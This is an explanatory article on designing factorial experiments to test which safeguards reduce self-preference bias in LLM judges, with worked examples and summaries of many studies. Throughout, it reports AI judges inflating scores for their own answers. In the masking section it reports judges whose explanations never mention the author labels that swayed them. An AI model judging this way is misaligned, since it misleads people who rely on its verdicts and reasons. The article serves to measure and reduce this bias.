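# Factorial experiments for finding which safeguards reduce bias in LLM-judged evaluations

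## What a factorial experiment on an evaluation pipeline is

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and measures the outcome under every combination of their settings. Statisticians developed the method for fertiliser trials in the 1920s and 1930s, and researchers now also use it in engineering, psychology and medicine. It also suits automated evaluations, in which an LLM judge (a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots) scores or ranks the outputs of other models.

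Many judges show self-preference, which means they favour their own output more than its quality justifies, sometimes enough to change a ranking. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference skewed scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, by up to 10 points. Researchers dispute how much of the measured preference is bias, since a strong model may simply write better answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the preference largely disappeared in unlabelled judging after controlling for quality and each judge's severity.

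Evaluation designers can use four common safeguards. They can hide who wrote each answer (identity masking, M), reword the answers (rewriting, R), tell the judge how to guard against the bias (judge instructions, J), or drop a judge's votes on its own work (self-exclusion, X). A factorial experiment switches these safeguards on and off in different combinations to measure how much each contributes and how much their effects overlap.

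### One evaluation, from question to leaderboard

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, built a pipeline that is easy to follow because the same 12 models write the questions, answer them and judge the answers. Each model wrote 35 questions, 420 in all, and every model answered every question. A model has habits of wording and tends to repeat its opinions, so when it judges its own answer, the text contains both. Rewriting changes the text before any judge receives it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by swapping just two words for synonyms.

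The next part of the pipeline is the judge's input. In *Agents-as-Peers*, a judge receives a question and its answers, and the designers decide whether to show model names and how to order the answers. A visible name is the most direct route for self-preference, and masking closes it by deleting the names or replacing them with neutral tags. The judge prompt of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reprints, tags the two competing outputs "m" and "M". Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that style can still reveal which model wrote an answer. Other parts of the input also affect ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated the same answer differently when they also received peer context, with some raising their ratings where others lowered them. An experimenter who switches masking on and off therefore has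 to keep the rest of the input constant.

The prompt also carries the grading criteria. Margalit and colleagues put correctness and faithfulness first, then completeness, clarity and usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 10. Criteria that leave room for taste give self-preference more room as well; Pombal and colleagues found more of it on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, though some survived even where a program could check the answer. Judge instructions act at this point. Prompt wording can certainly move verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, report that detailed prompts cut leniency by 28.9 percentage points, with little change in accuracy. (Leniency in their sense is the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer, which is a different thing from self-preference.)

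The judge then returns a verdict, which may be a score, a choice between two answers, a pass or fail on one criterion, or a complete ranking. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) used rankings of anonymised answers that included the judge's own. The format affects the bias. Pombal and colleagues measured far more self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they scored answers one at a time. None of the four safeguards changes the format, so an experiment on them should fix it in advance.

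Finally, software combines the verdicts into one number per model and ranks the models. At this step, self-exclusion removes the scores a model gave itself from that model's average. In *Agents-as-Peers*, 11 scores therefore count for each answer instead of 12, and the ranking is based on 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgments. A judge may also favour models from its own family, and self-exclusion doesn't remove those scores.

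### Four cells, worked through

A factor is something the experimenter varies, and its levels are the settings it can take. Each safeguard here is a factor with two levels, off and on. A cell, often called a run in statistics books, is one combination of levels, such as masking on and rewriting off. A call is one request to a judge model, and a cell usually needs many. If a call covers one judge and one question, a single pass of *Agents-as-Peers* takes 12 × 420 = 5,040 calls.

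Each cell yields a result, which in this example is score inflation (a model's score from the whole pipeline minus its score from a reference, such as outside judges or known answers). In a real case from Mahbub and Feng, the model DeepSeek-V3 beat its rivals in 73% of comparisons when it judged them itself and in 66% according to the answer key, an inflation of 7 percentage points.

No published study appears to have crossed all four safeguards, so the numbers below are invented. They cover masking and rewriting only.

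| Invented score inflation, percentage points | Rewriting off | Rewriting on |
|---|---|---|
| Masking off | 12 | 8 |
| Masking on | 9 | 7 |

The main effect of a factor is the mean result with the factor on minus the mean result with it off, averaged over the settings of the other factors. Masking lowers inflation by 3 points when rewriting is off (from 12 to 9) and by 1 point when rewriting is on (from 8 to 7). Its main effect is the average of those two changes:

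M = ½ [(9 − 12) + (7 − 8)] = ½ (−3 − 1) = −2

Rewriting lowers inflation by 4 points without masking and by 2 points with it:

R = ½ [(8 − 12) + (7 − 9)] = ½ (−4 − 2) = −3

The interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the other's setting. For two factors it is half the difference between the two conditional effects, here the effect of masking with rewriting on minus its effect with rewriting off:

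MR = ½ [(7 − 8) − (9 − 12)] = ½ (−1 + 3) = +1

Calculating the interaction from the effect of rewriting gives the same answer, ½ [(−2) − (−4)] = +1. The two safeguards overlap. If they had worked independently, turning both on would have removed 3 + 4 = 7 points and left an inflation of 5. Inflation was 7 instead, because rewriting would have removed some of what masking removes anyway. Both main effects are negative because both safeguards reduce inflation, so a positive interaction means that together they reduce it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

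The interaction could plausibly have either sign. Both safeguards may remove clues to authorship, so that each matters less when the other is in place, which would make the interaction positive. Or rewriting may do little while the author's name still appears above the answer, and start to work only when masking removes it, which would make the interaction negative. We can't determine the sign without data from the fourth cell, however much we have from the other three.

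The factor of one half is a convention. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace it in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* to the statistician Frank Yates, who had two reasons for it in 1935. It gives main effects and interactions the same precision, and it lets a reader recover the conditional effects by adding and subtracting. The effect of masking alone is −2 − 1 = −3, and the effect of masking on top of rewriting is −2 + 1 = −1. Software does not always follow the convention, so a reported interaction is hard to interpret without knowing how the levels were coded. Pashley and Bind (2021) note in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* that a regression that codes the levels as −1 and +1 returns every effect divided by two, so the interaction above would be 0.5. Coding the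 levels as 0 and 1 would make it 2.

Chae and colleagues published a table of this shape with almost no interaction. They asked ten models to rate selections of story elements, and crossed the label shown to the judge ("your own selection" or "another language model") with the selection's true source. The "own" label raised the average rating by about 0.4 of a point on a seven-point scale, and by nearly the same amount whether the label was true or false. One number is therefore enough to describe the label's effect, unlike in the invented example, where the effect of masking is not −2 in either column.

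Margalit and colleagues varied whether names were visible and whether answer order was shuffled, but ran only three of the four combinations that a full factorial experiment requires. They left out visible names in a fixed order. They could therefore measure the effect of names only when the order was shuffled, and the effect of order only when names were hidden. They could not tell whether names matter more when the order is fixed.

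### Why a team wants the separate contributions

Suppose a team already runs masking and rewriting together, has an inflation of 7, and wants to drop one of them. On the invented numbers, dropping masking raises inflation to 8 and dropping rewriting raises it to 9. Rewriting is more effective but also more expensive. A pipeline the size of *Agents-as-Peers* has 12 × 420 = 5,040 answers, and rewriting each with its own request to a model would add as many requests as a whole pass of judging. The team might reasonably keep only masking and accept 2 extra points of inflation to save money. The main effects of −2 and −3 overstate both increases by 1 point, because they average over settings that the team does not use.

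All four safeguards have drawbacks besides the money they cost, though masking probably has the fewest. After rewriting, the judge scores a text that the candidate model did not write, and any loss of quality lowers that model's score. Mahbub and Feng checked for this with human raters on 500 examples and found their two-word swaps harmless, but a heavier rewrite, in which the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, made self-preference worse. Longer instructions lengthen every prompt and may make a judge stricter or more lenient towards all candidates. Self-exclusion gives each model a slightly different panel, and because judges differ in severity, a model that judges severely avoids its own harsh scoring.

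Medicine has a tradition of running factorial trials on the assumption that the treatments don't interact. Walwyn and colleagues describe the best-known example, the ISIS-2 trial, which assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. If the two drugs act independently, a single trial can use every patient to estimate both effects. The assumption is risky for safeguards. Two drugs may well act on a disease by separate routes, but the safeguards all aim at the same bias, so overlap between them should be the default expectation. In the four invented cells, assuming no interaction would put the effect of masking on its own at −2, whereas the effect calculated directly from the cells is −3.

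A well-documented pipeline still needs an experiment. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a template for describing LLM judges, in which users record the model, the final prompts, the scoring function and the costs. A reader could rebuild a pipeline from such a record and still not know which of its safeguards reduce bias. Vaugrante and Hagendorff observe that no standards exist for designing judges and that researchers typically choose prompt, scale and model by intuition.

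Some groups have begun to run factorial experiments on LLM pipelines, though with other factors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff crossed three prompts, four rating scales and ten models, for 120 cells. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, tested four judge prompts by crossing two factors, whether the prompt included a reference answer and whether it included worked examples together with step-by-step reasoning. *EO-Agents* (2026) is the closest in aim. Its pipeline proposes research hypotheses using three roles (filter, generator and judge), and the experiment tried two models in each role, for eight cells, to divide the variation in scores among the factors and their interactions. It also had a "blind" judging condition, but this hid background data from the judge rather than authorship.

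### From fertiliser to fractions

Experiments of this form go back at least to the 1840s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, but the theory came later. In 1919 the station's director, Sir John Russell, hired a young mathematician, Ronald Fisher, to see whether he could get more out of its records. In a 1926 article, Russell advised experimenters that "only one question should be asked at a time". Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, thinks Russell's article probably prompted Fisher's reply in the same journal.

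That reply came from Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, which called the one-question rule wholly mistaken and held that Nature "will best respond to a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". Fisher argued that factorial experiments are efficient because the same plots serve every comparison, but thought it more important that a conclusion about one factor is worth more if it has held up while the others varied. According to Speed, Fisher could not then have pointed to a single experiment successfully designed and analysed on these principles. *Field experiments of factorial design* (Wishart, 1938) records that the first 2 × 2 × 2 field experiment followed at Woburn in 1928, with two levels each of nitrogen, potash and phosphate.

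Fisher's early name for such designs was "complex" experiments, and the term "factorial" came into use in 1935. *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) defines them as experiments that include all combinations of several sets of treatments. Yates wrote this working manual for people who already accepted the case for factorials but had trouble laying them out and analysing the results.

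Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because each added two-level factor doubles the number of cells. Four safeguards need 16 cells, and ten factors need 1,024. In 1945 the British statistician David Finney introduced fractional designs, which run a chosen subset of the cells. Running fewer cells causes aliasing, which means the data cannot separate certain effects from one another. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946) concluded that aliasing makes fractional designs of little use with fewer than five factors, and only four safeguards are considered here.

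## Choosing the measure of bias

Each cell of a factorial experiment needs a number for bias. Subtracting the average score a judge gives other models' answers from the average it gives its own does not isolate bias, because a model that writes better answers than the others will show a large gap even if it judges fairly. Researchers have found several ways to account for answer quality, each with its own assumptions, and two measures can differ in sign for the same judge.

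### Self-preference as an interaction

An answer's score depends on which model wrote it and which model judged it. If author and judge are the two factors, self-preference is the interaction between them, the extra score an answer gets when the same model fills both roles. The smallest case has two models, and the example below uses invented numbers.

| Invented mean score out of 10 | Answers by A | Answers by B |
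|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 |
| Judge B | 7 | 6 |

Judge A rates its own answers 2 points above B's. Judge B also prefers A's answers, by 1 point, so quality probably accounts for some of the gap. The interaction, calculated as it was for masking and rewriting, is ½ [(8 − 6) − (7 − 6)] = 0.5. It doesn't show which model is biased, because judge A may be adding a point to its own answers, or judge B may be adding a point to its own while judge A is more lenient. Distinguishing these cases requires more than two models.

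For any number of models, the mean score that judge j gives candidate c splits into four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall mean, a_j is judge j's leniency, b_c is candidate c's quality as rated by the whole panel, and γ_jc is the remainder for that pairing. The a terms sum to zero, as do the b terms, and the γ terms sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. The self-preference of model f is γ_ff.

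Suppose K models judge one another. Comparing f's own answers with the other candidates, all judged by f, gives

P(f,f) − mean of P(f,c) over the other candidates = K/(K−1) × (b_f + γ_ff)

The judge's leniency cancels because it affects both terms, but quality stays in. (The multiplier arises because the b terms sum to zero, so the other candidates' b terms average −b_f/(K−1). The γ terms behave in the same way.) Comparing f with the other judges, all scoring f's answers, gives

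P(f,f) − mean of P(j,f) over the other judges = K/(K−1) × (a_f + γ_ff)

Comparing judges on the same candidate cancels the candidate's quality but leaves the judges' leniency, which is easier to remove than quality. When judges vote between pairs of answers or rank a complete list, each gives out the same total, so all judges have the same mean and every leniency term a_j is zero. The comparison then isolates γ.

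*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for pairwise votes and tests how much it matters. One judge from each of four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) voted on all six pairings of the families, in both orders, for 194 prompts, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output, so the experiment measured favour towards a family rather than strict self-preference, but the algebra is the same.

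The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, compared with 54.4% from the other three, and the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, compared with 42.1%. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would make Qwen look heavily biased and Yi fair, because the Qwen judge gave other families an average of 46.0%, 16 points less than its own, while the Yi judge gave them 50.1%.

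Across the four families, the naive gap had a correlation of 0.95 with ability, as estimated from each family's win rate. Four points alone are weak evidence of a correlation, but the algebra also predicts it. The corrected lift was positive for all four families and averaged 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). This average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0.

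### Three measures from the same judgments

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. The same models then acted as judges. Each judge received all eight answers to a question without names, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria, and ranked them from best to worst. These judgments yield three measures:

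- Answer Rank Bias is the average rank that the other seven judges give an answer minus the rank that its author gives it. A positive value means the author placed it nearer the top.
- Answer Score Bias is the score the author gives the answer minus the average score from the other judges.
- Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own.

Answer Rank Bias and Answer Score Bias both compare how different judges rate the same answer, so the answer's quality cancels out. Answer Score Bias is still affected by how lenient each judge is, which Answer Rank Bias avoids by using ranks instead of raw scores. Own-Answer Win Rate compares different candidates' answers within one judge's ranking, so it also reflects differences in answer quality.

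| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Answer Score Bias (points) | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher than the others did and above 93.7% of their rivals. Its scores suggest a bias against itself, probably because Terra scores all models harshly, so a large negative a_f outweighs a positive γ_ff. Win rates can also mislead. Claude Opus 5 has the highest, but this may reflect the quality of its answers, which the other judges also ranked first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers below their rivals in most comparisons, so its win rate would suggest no bias, but it still placed them higher than the rest of the panel did.

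Answer Rank Bias was positive for all eight judges and averaged 1.22 places. It is the most trustworthy of the three measures for comparing judges, but a model whose answers already rank near the top cannot score high on it. The published figures imply that the other judges gave Opus's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus's bias could hardly have exceeded 1.0, and it was 0.97.

With rankings, one judge's bias can also affect another's result, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the rest down. If seven judges each moved their own answers up by 1.2 places, an eighth judge with no bias would still appear to favor its own answer by about 1.2 ÷ 7 = 0.17 places. Lastly, the panel is the only standard of quality here, since physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A judge that was right about its own answer when the others were wrong would therefore count as biased.

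Comparing judges on the same candidate does not always reveal a bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) used four judges to compare summaries of 200 news articles. GPT-OSS-120b was the only judge that had also written summaries, and overall it favored its own no more than the other three judges did. The summaries were all similar in length and close to paraphrases of one another, so the judges may have had little basis for preferring one over another.

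### Leniency that looks like favouritism

The additive model assumes that a lenient judge is equally lenient towards strong and weak answers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) shows what can happen when that is false. It examines reviews at machine-learning conferences, where both the paper and the review may have been written with an LLM's help. At one conference, LLM-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra 0.38 points for LLM-assisted papers look like favouritism.

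When only reviews of the same paper were compared, the estimate shrank to 0.10 and was no longer clearly different from zero. LLM-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak.

Chae and colleagues met a similar problem in the unlabelled half of their study. On a seven-point scale, the raw gap between a judge's ratings of its own and others' selections ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After they fitted a regression that gave every judge and every author its own baseline, the average self-preference was 0.18. Two of the ten judges had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, and excluding them lowered the estimate to 0.003. Excluding judges based on their own ratings is risky, but there was also no significant self-preference in a second statistical model that kept all ten and let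 the effect vary between judges.

### Other ways to hold quality constant

A regression can allow for judges that compress the scale, provided it has an outside measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and fitted, in simplified form,

judge's score = δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j × (1 if the answer is the judge's own, otherwise 0)

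The intercept δ_j accounts for leniency and the slope β_j for compression, so γ_j measures the bonus a judge gives its own work. The full statistical model also has terms for the LLM's family and the rating criterion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive bonuses, and Llama 3 8B had a negative one.

The method assumes that, apart from self-preference, a judge rates answers the way people do. If a judge favors long answers more than people do but writes short ones, the regression will understate its self-preference. Adding a control for length barely changed the estimates, which suggests that length isn't a major problem, but other stylistic preferences could still bias them.

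Human ratings are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced them with the combined vote of three strong LLM judges that were not among the models being compared. They call these votes gold judgments. Their measure of bias is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate of those answers under the gold judgments.

In one contest between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen awarded itself 52.3% of wins and Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%, which suggests a small self-preference. The gold figure was 54.5%, so if anything Qwen had underrated itself. This conclusion assumes that the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out, and that a judge's bias has little to do with the difference in quality between the answers. In a check on 100 comparisons between the same Llama model and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gold and human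 judgments agreed on 74, and the overall win rates differed by 3 points, more than the 2.2 points by which Qwen appeared to underrate itself.

Another option is to compare only answers of about equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two benchmark models score every answer out of 10 and kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

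LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 percentage points. The method assumes that answers with equal scores are equal in quality, but the scores are noisy. When the two benchmark models scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the tolerance. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels in 79.8% of deliberately hard cases.

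Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, observe that a judge tends to judge badly on questions it also answers badly. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second as self-preference.

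An evaluator-quality baseline compares the chance a judge gives its own wrong answers with the chance it gives other models' wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a 30.6% chance and other models' wrong answers 5.1 points more, so it showed no self-preference. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across reruns of four earlier studies, only 51% of the findings stayed statistically significant, and the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured.

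The baseline assumes that the two inferior answers are equally tempting to the judge, apart from who wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues found similar results when they kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which supports the assumption for questions with a definite answer. The assumption is harder to defend for open-ended tasks, where an answer can be inferior in many ways.

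The choice among these methods should probably depend first on whether the task has right and wrong answers. If it does, the evaluator-quality baseline is cheap and strict. For open-ended tasks, human ratings are the best reference if the budget allows. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for LLM scores of 2,000 answers and estimated that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

### Score inflation, which exists in every cell

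All of these methods need a judge's verdict on its own answer. Self-exclusion discards that verdict, so a judge-level gap is undefined in half the cells of an experiment that includes self-exclusion. If a team kept collecting the self-votes and left them out of the average, the gap would be the same with self-exclusion on or off, because self-exclusion changes only how votes are averaged. The safeguard would then appear to do nothing.

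The main outcome should therefore be score inflation, which is the model's final pipeline score minus its reference score. It can be calculated in every cell, whether or not self-votes count, and it includes favour from judges of the same family. It is also closer to what leaderboard readers care about, because one judge's bias may hardly move the final score. In a panel of K equally weighted judges, a self-vote shifts a model's average by 1/K of the judge-level gap. GPT-5.6 Terra's gap of 2.22 places shifted its average rank by only 2.22 ÷ 8 = 0.28 places in a panel of eight. With a single judge, the shift would have been the full 2.22 places.

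The reference for measuring inflation has to come from outside the pipeline. If it were the average of the other judges in the same cell, self-exclusion would reduce inflation to zero by definition. Known answers, human ratings, or judges from model families with no candidate in the contest would all work.

A reference that stays the same in every cell cancels out of every main effect and interaction. In the invented four-cell table, a reference 2 points higher would turn the inflations of 12, 9, 8 and 7 into 10, 7, 6 and 5, and the effects would still be −2, −3 and +1. An imperfect reference can therefore still show which safeguard reduces bias more, but not how much bias remains or whether a safeguard has overcorrected and begun to penalise the model.

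Rewriting is the exception, because it changes the text. If the reference covers only the original answers, any loss of quality from rewriting will look like a reduction in bias. The reference judges should score the rewritten answers too, and the team should report the difference between the two reference scores as the quality lost to rewriting.

Raw scores are a poor basis for measuring inflation. If judge instructions make every judge half a point stricter, every model's inflation falls by half a point, even though no model has lost an advantage. Win rates and ranks avoid this problem, but a model can gain only if another loses, so inflation averages about zero over all the candidates. The team therefore has to name in advance the model or models whose inflation it will record.

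The panel of judges and the handling of answer order should also stay fixed across cells. When Awuni and colleagues replaced a family-balanced panel with one in which a judge shared a family with one candidate, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed. Their judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. They counted those pairs as ties, which removes any real preference along with the effect of position. On the pairs with a consistent winner, the lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, although selecting those pairs also changes the mix of judges. A safeguard that made judges less sensitive to order could therefore raise the measured bias without making any judge more partial.

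### Recording accuracy as well

A low bias figure means little without a figure for accuracy, because a judge that picks winners at random has no self-preference but is useless. In Yang and colleagues' results, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a bias of almost exactly zero, but it chose its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and chose other models' designated answers just as rarely. It was probably responding to the answers' position rather than their content.

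A safeguard could also lower a good judge's inflation without reducing its bias. Suppose a safeguard left the bias of DeepSeek-V3 in Mahbub and Feng's experiment unchanged but replaced 30% of the model's verdicts with coin tosses. The model's win rate by its own judgment would fall from 73% to 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 50 = 66%, which matches its win rate by the answer key, so its inflation would be zero. The same noise would raise a weak model's win rate towards 50% and add inflation.

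Yang and colleagues guard against this by testing each judge on 100 pairs of answers whose quality scores differ by at least 2.5 points out of 10. They accept a judge only if it picks the better answer at least 80% of the time. A factorial experiment can run a similar test in every cell, using the same pairs. Neither answer in a pair should come from the judge's own model or family, so that self-preference cannot affect the accuracy figure. If a safeguard lowers both inflation and accuracy, the team should suspect added noise before crediting the safeguard with removing bias.

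## Defining the four safeguards as factors

A safeguard's measured effect is the difference in results between its "on" and "off" settings, so it depends on how both are defined. Hiding the name "GPT-5.6 Terra" and hiding the words "your own selection" are both masking, but experiments have suggested that they have opposite effects. Safeguards can also have side effects. For example, rewriting may shorten an answer, and self-exclusion changes which models judge it. The settings below would suit a team that currently shows model names to its judges and counts every vote.

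| Safeguard | Off | On | Same in both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (M) | True model name above each answer | Neutral tag, such as "Answer 3" | Order of answers, rest of the prompt |
| Rewriting (R) | Original text | Every answer paraphrased by one outside model | Content, formatting and, as far as possible, length |
| Judge instructions (J) | Task, criteria and output format | The same, plus a fixed paragraph asking for impartiality | Criteria, output format |
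| Self-exclusion (X) | Every vote counts | Each judge's vote on its own answer dropped | Panel, rule for combining votes |

### Masking

An experimenter can show the judge an answer's true author, a false author, a bare label such as "your own answer", or no label. Some pipelines show true names by default, and bare labels can arise when a model reviews its own drafts. Experimenters use false labels to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

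Chae and colleagues used bare labels, half of them false. Each item was a set of 20 one-sentence story elements that a model had picked from a shared pool of 200, so it contained none of that model's own wording. For each of ten judges, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. In each pair, the judge had picked one set and another model had picked the other. The judge then rated both sets under both labels, three times each. They planned 10 × 40 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 4,800 runs.

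The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on average, ranging from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality (how much the story elements depend on one another). True authorship made no detectable difference, as one would expect after such close matching.

Both halves of that comparison carry a label, so the effect of masking has to be measured against the unlabelled ratings of the same sets. On average across the published figures for the ten judges, the "own" label raised ratings by 0.15 points and the "another language model" label lowered them by 0.28. About two thirds of the gap between the two labels therefore came from marking down other models' work. Judges varied considerably. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings of its own work and left the rest alone, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings of other models' work and left its own alone. A team that tracked only the scores models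 give themselves would miss most of masking's effect here.

The effect also depends on the criterion. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, scored out of 10, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty by 0.24 points and for excitement by 0.21, but lowered ratings for feasibility by 0.12.

Ansari and colleagues tested true names and found a small effect in the other direction, with masking slightly increasing self-preference. They took 200 of their medical questions and had the same eight judges rank the same eight answers with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Without names, judges placed their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did. With names, they placed them 1.15 places higher, a reduction of 0.094 places (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148). Seven of the eight judges showed less self-preference with names, but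 only the change for Claude Opus 5 remained significant after correcting for the eight tests.

The findings most likely conflict because the judges could tell more from the medical answers than from the story elements. The story elements came from a shared pool and had no authorial style, and Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference without labels, so almost nothing except the label could produce a preference. The medical answers were ordinary prose, and judges favoured their own by more than one place even without names, so a name may add little to the preference the text already produces.

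The labels also differ in what the judge must recognize. "Your own selection" needs no interpretation, but "GPT-5.6 Terra" requires the judge to recognize its own version name, which it may not be able to do. Real names carry reputations too. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with three commercial judges in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

Ansari and colleagues' measure can't detect an effect of reputation that all judges share. If a famous name moves an answer up one place for every judge, the leaderboard changes but the difference between judges stays the same. Reputation might even explain the result for Claude Opus 5, whose answers already ranked near the top. If its name led the other judges to rank those answers even higher, its own judge had less room to rank them higher than the others did. Score inflation would include the effect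 of reputation, as long as the reference judges never see names.

Ansari and colleagues describe the names as the only difference between their two conditions, but in the blind condition they also told judges not to infer which model had written an answer. That instruction makes no sense when the names are visible. If they dropped it there, their comparison measures the combined effect of masking and the instruction. A factorial experiment would vary the two separately.

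Labels can also make a model favour a peer's answer over its own. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran such debates between copies of the same model, with and without labels showing which earlier answer was the model's own and which was its peer's. On a set of medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B with labels switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of the cases where the two answers differed and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, the gap was 2.4 points.

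Copies of the same model should on average find each other's answers as convincing as their own, so the gap should be zero if the labels have no influence. The labelled gap minus the unlabelled gap is therefore a fair measure of the labels' effect. Choi and colleagues found that this difference favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Removing the labels also made Qwen2.5-32B 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer.

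Debate encourages a model to change its answer, which may be why labelling an answer as the model's own counts against it in debate but in its favour when a judge is giving scores. In both settings, the text offered few clues to authorship and the label had a large effect. Masking should therefore matter most when answers are short or similar in style, or when rewriting has removed the stylistic clues.

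Every answer should also carry the same kind of tag in place of a name. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) attached invented sources to pairs of answers and then swapped the sources. Six judges tended to prefer "expert" to "human", "human" to "LLM", and "LLM" to "unknown". A team that replaced only some of the names with "unknown" would therefore put those answers at a disadvantage.

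An experimenter has to compare verdicts with and without a label to see whether it influenced the judges, because their explanations won't reveal this. Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges almost never mentioned the source in their explanations, usually in 0% of cases and rarely in more than 2%.

For a leaderboard, the natural "off" setting is the model's true name, because the team would otherwise show it. A pipeline in which models review their own work should use the label "your own answer" instead. In either case, the team should also search the answers for places where a model names itself, since a tag above the answer won't hide those.

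### Rewriting

Mahbub and Feng tested two kinds of rewriting and got opposite results. Their five judges first answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, giving a choice and a short reason each time. Each judge then compared its own answer with a rival's. The researchers kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and called self-preference harmful when the judge chose its own wrong answer.

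In the lighter version, an outside model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers. In a follow-up with four more judges, the share of such cases they got right rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, including a rise from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral-Small-24B.

Mahbub and Feng expected this because they think judges favour text they recognise as their own. Recognition and harmful self-preference were correlated (0.63). But the four extra judges' ability to recognise their own answers fell by only 1 to 3 points after the swap, so reduced recognition may be only part of the explanation.

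The swap might instead have worked by making the answer worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng also showed the original and altered answers to judges that had written neither answer being compared. Lower quality should reduce an answer's support among all judges, whereas failure to recognize the answer can affect only its author's support. If, to use invented numbers, the author's support for an altered answer fell by 10 points and the outside judges' support fell by 2, quality would account for about 2 points and the other 8 would be specific to the author. In the real data, every judge reacted much more strongly to the swaps when the altered answer was its own.

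The same check can help a team choose a rewriting method before the main experiment. Mahbub and Feng applied it to four-word swaps, deliberate spelling errors and an existing tool for disguising authorship. They argue that a good method changes the author's verdicts a lot and outsiders' verdicts very little.

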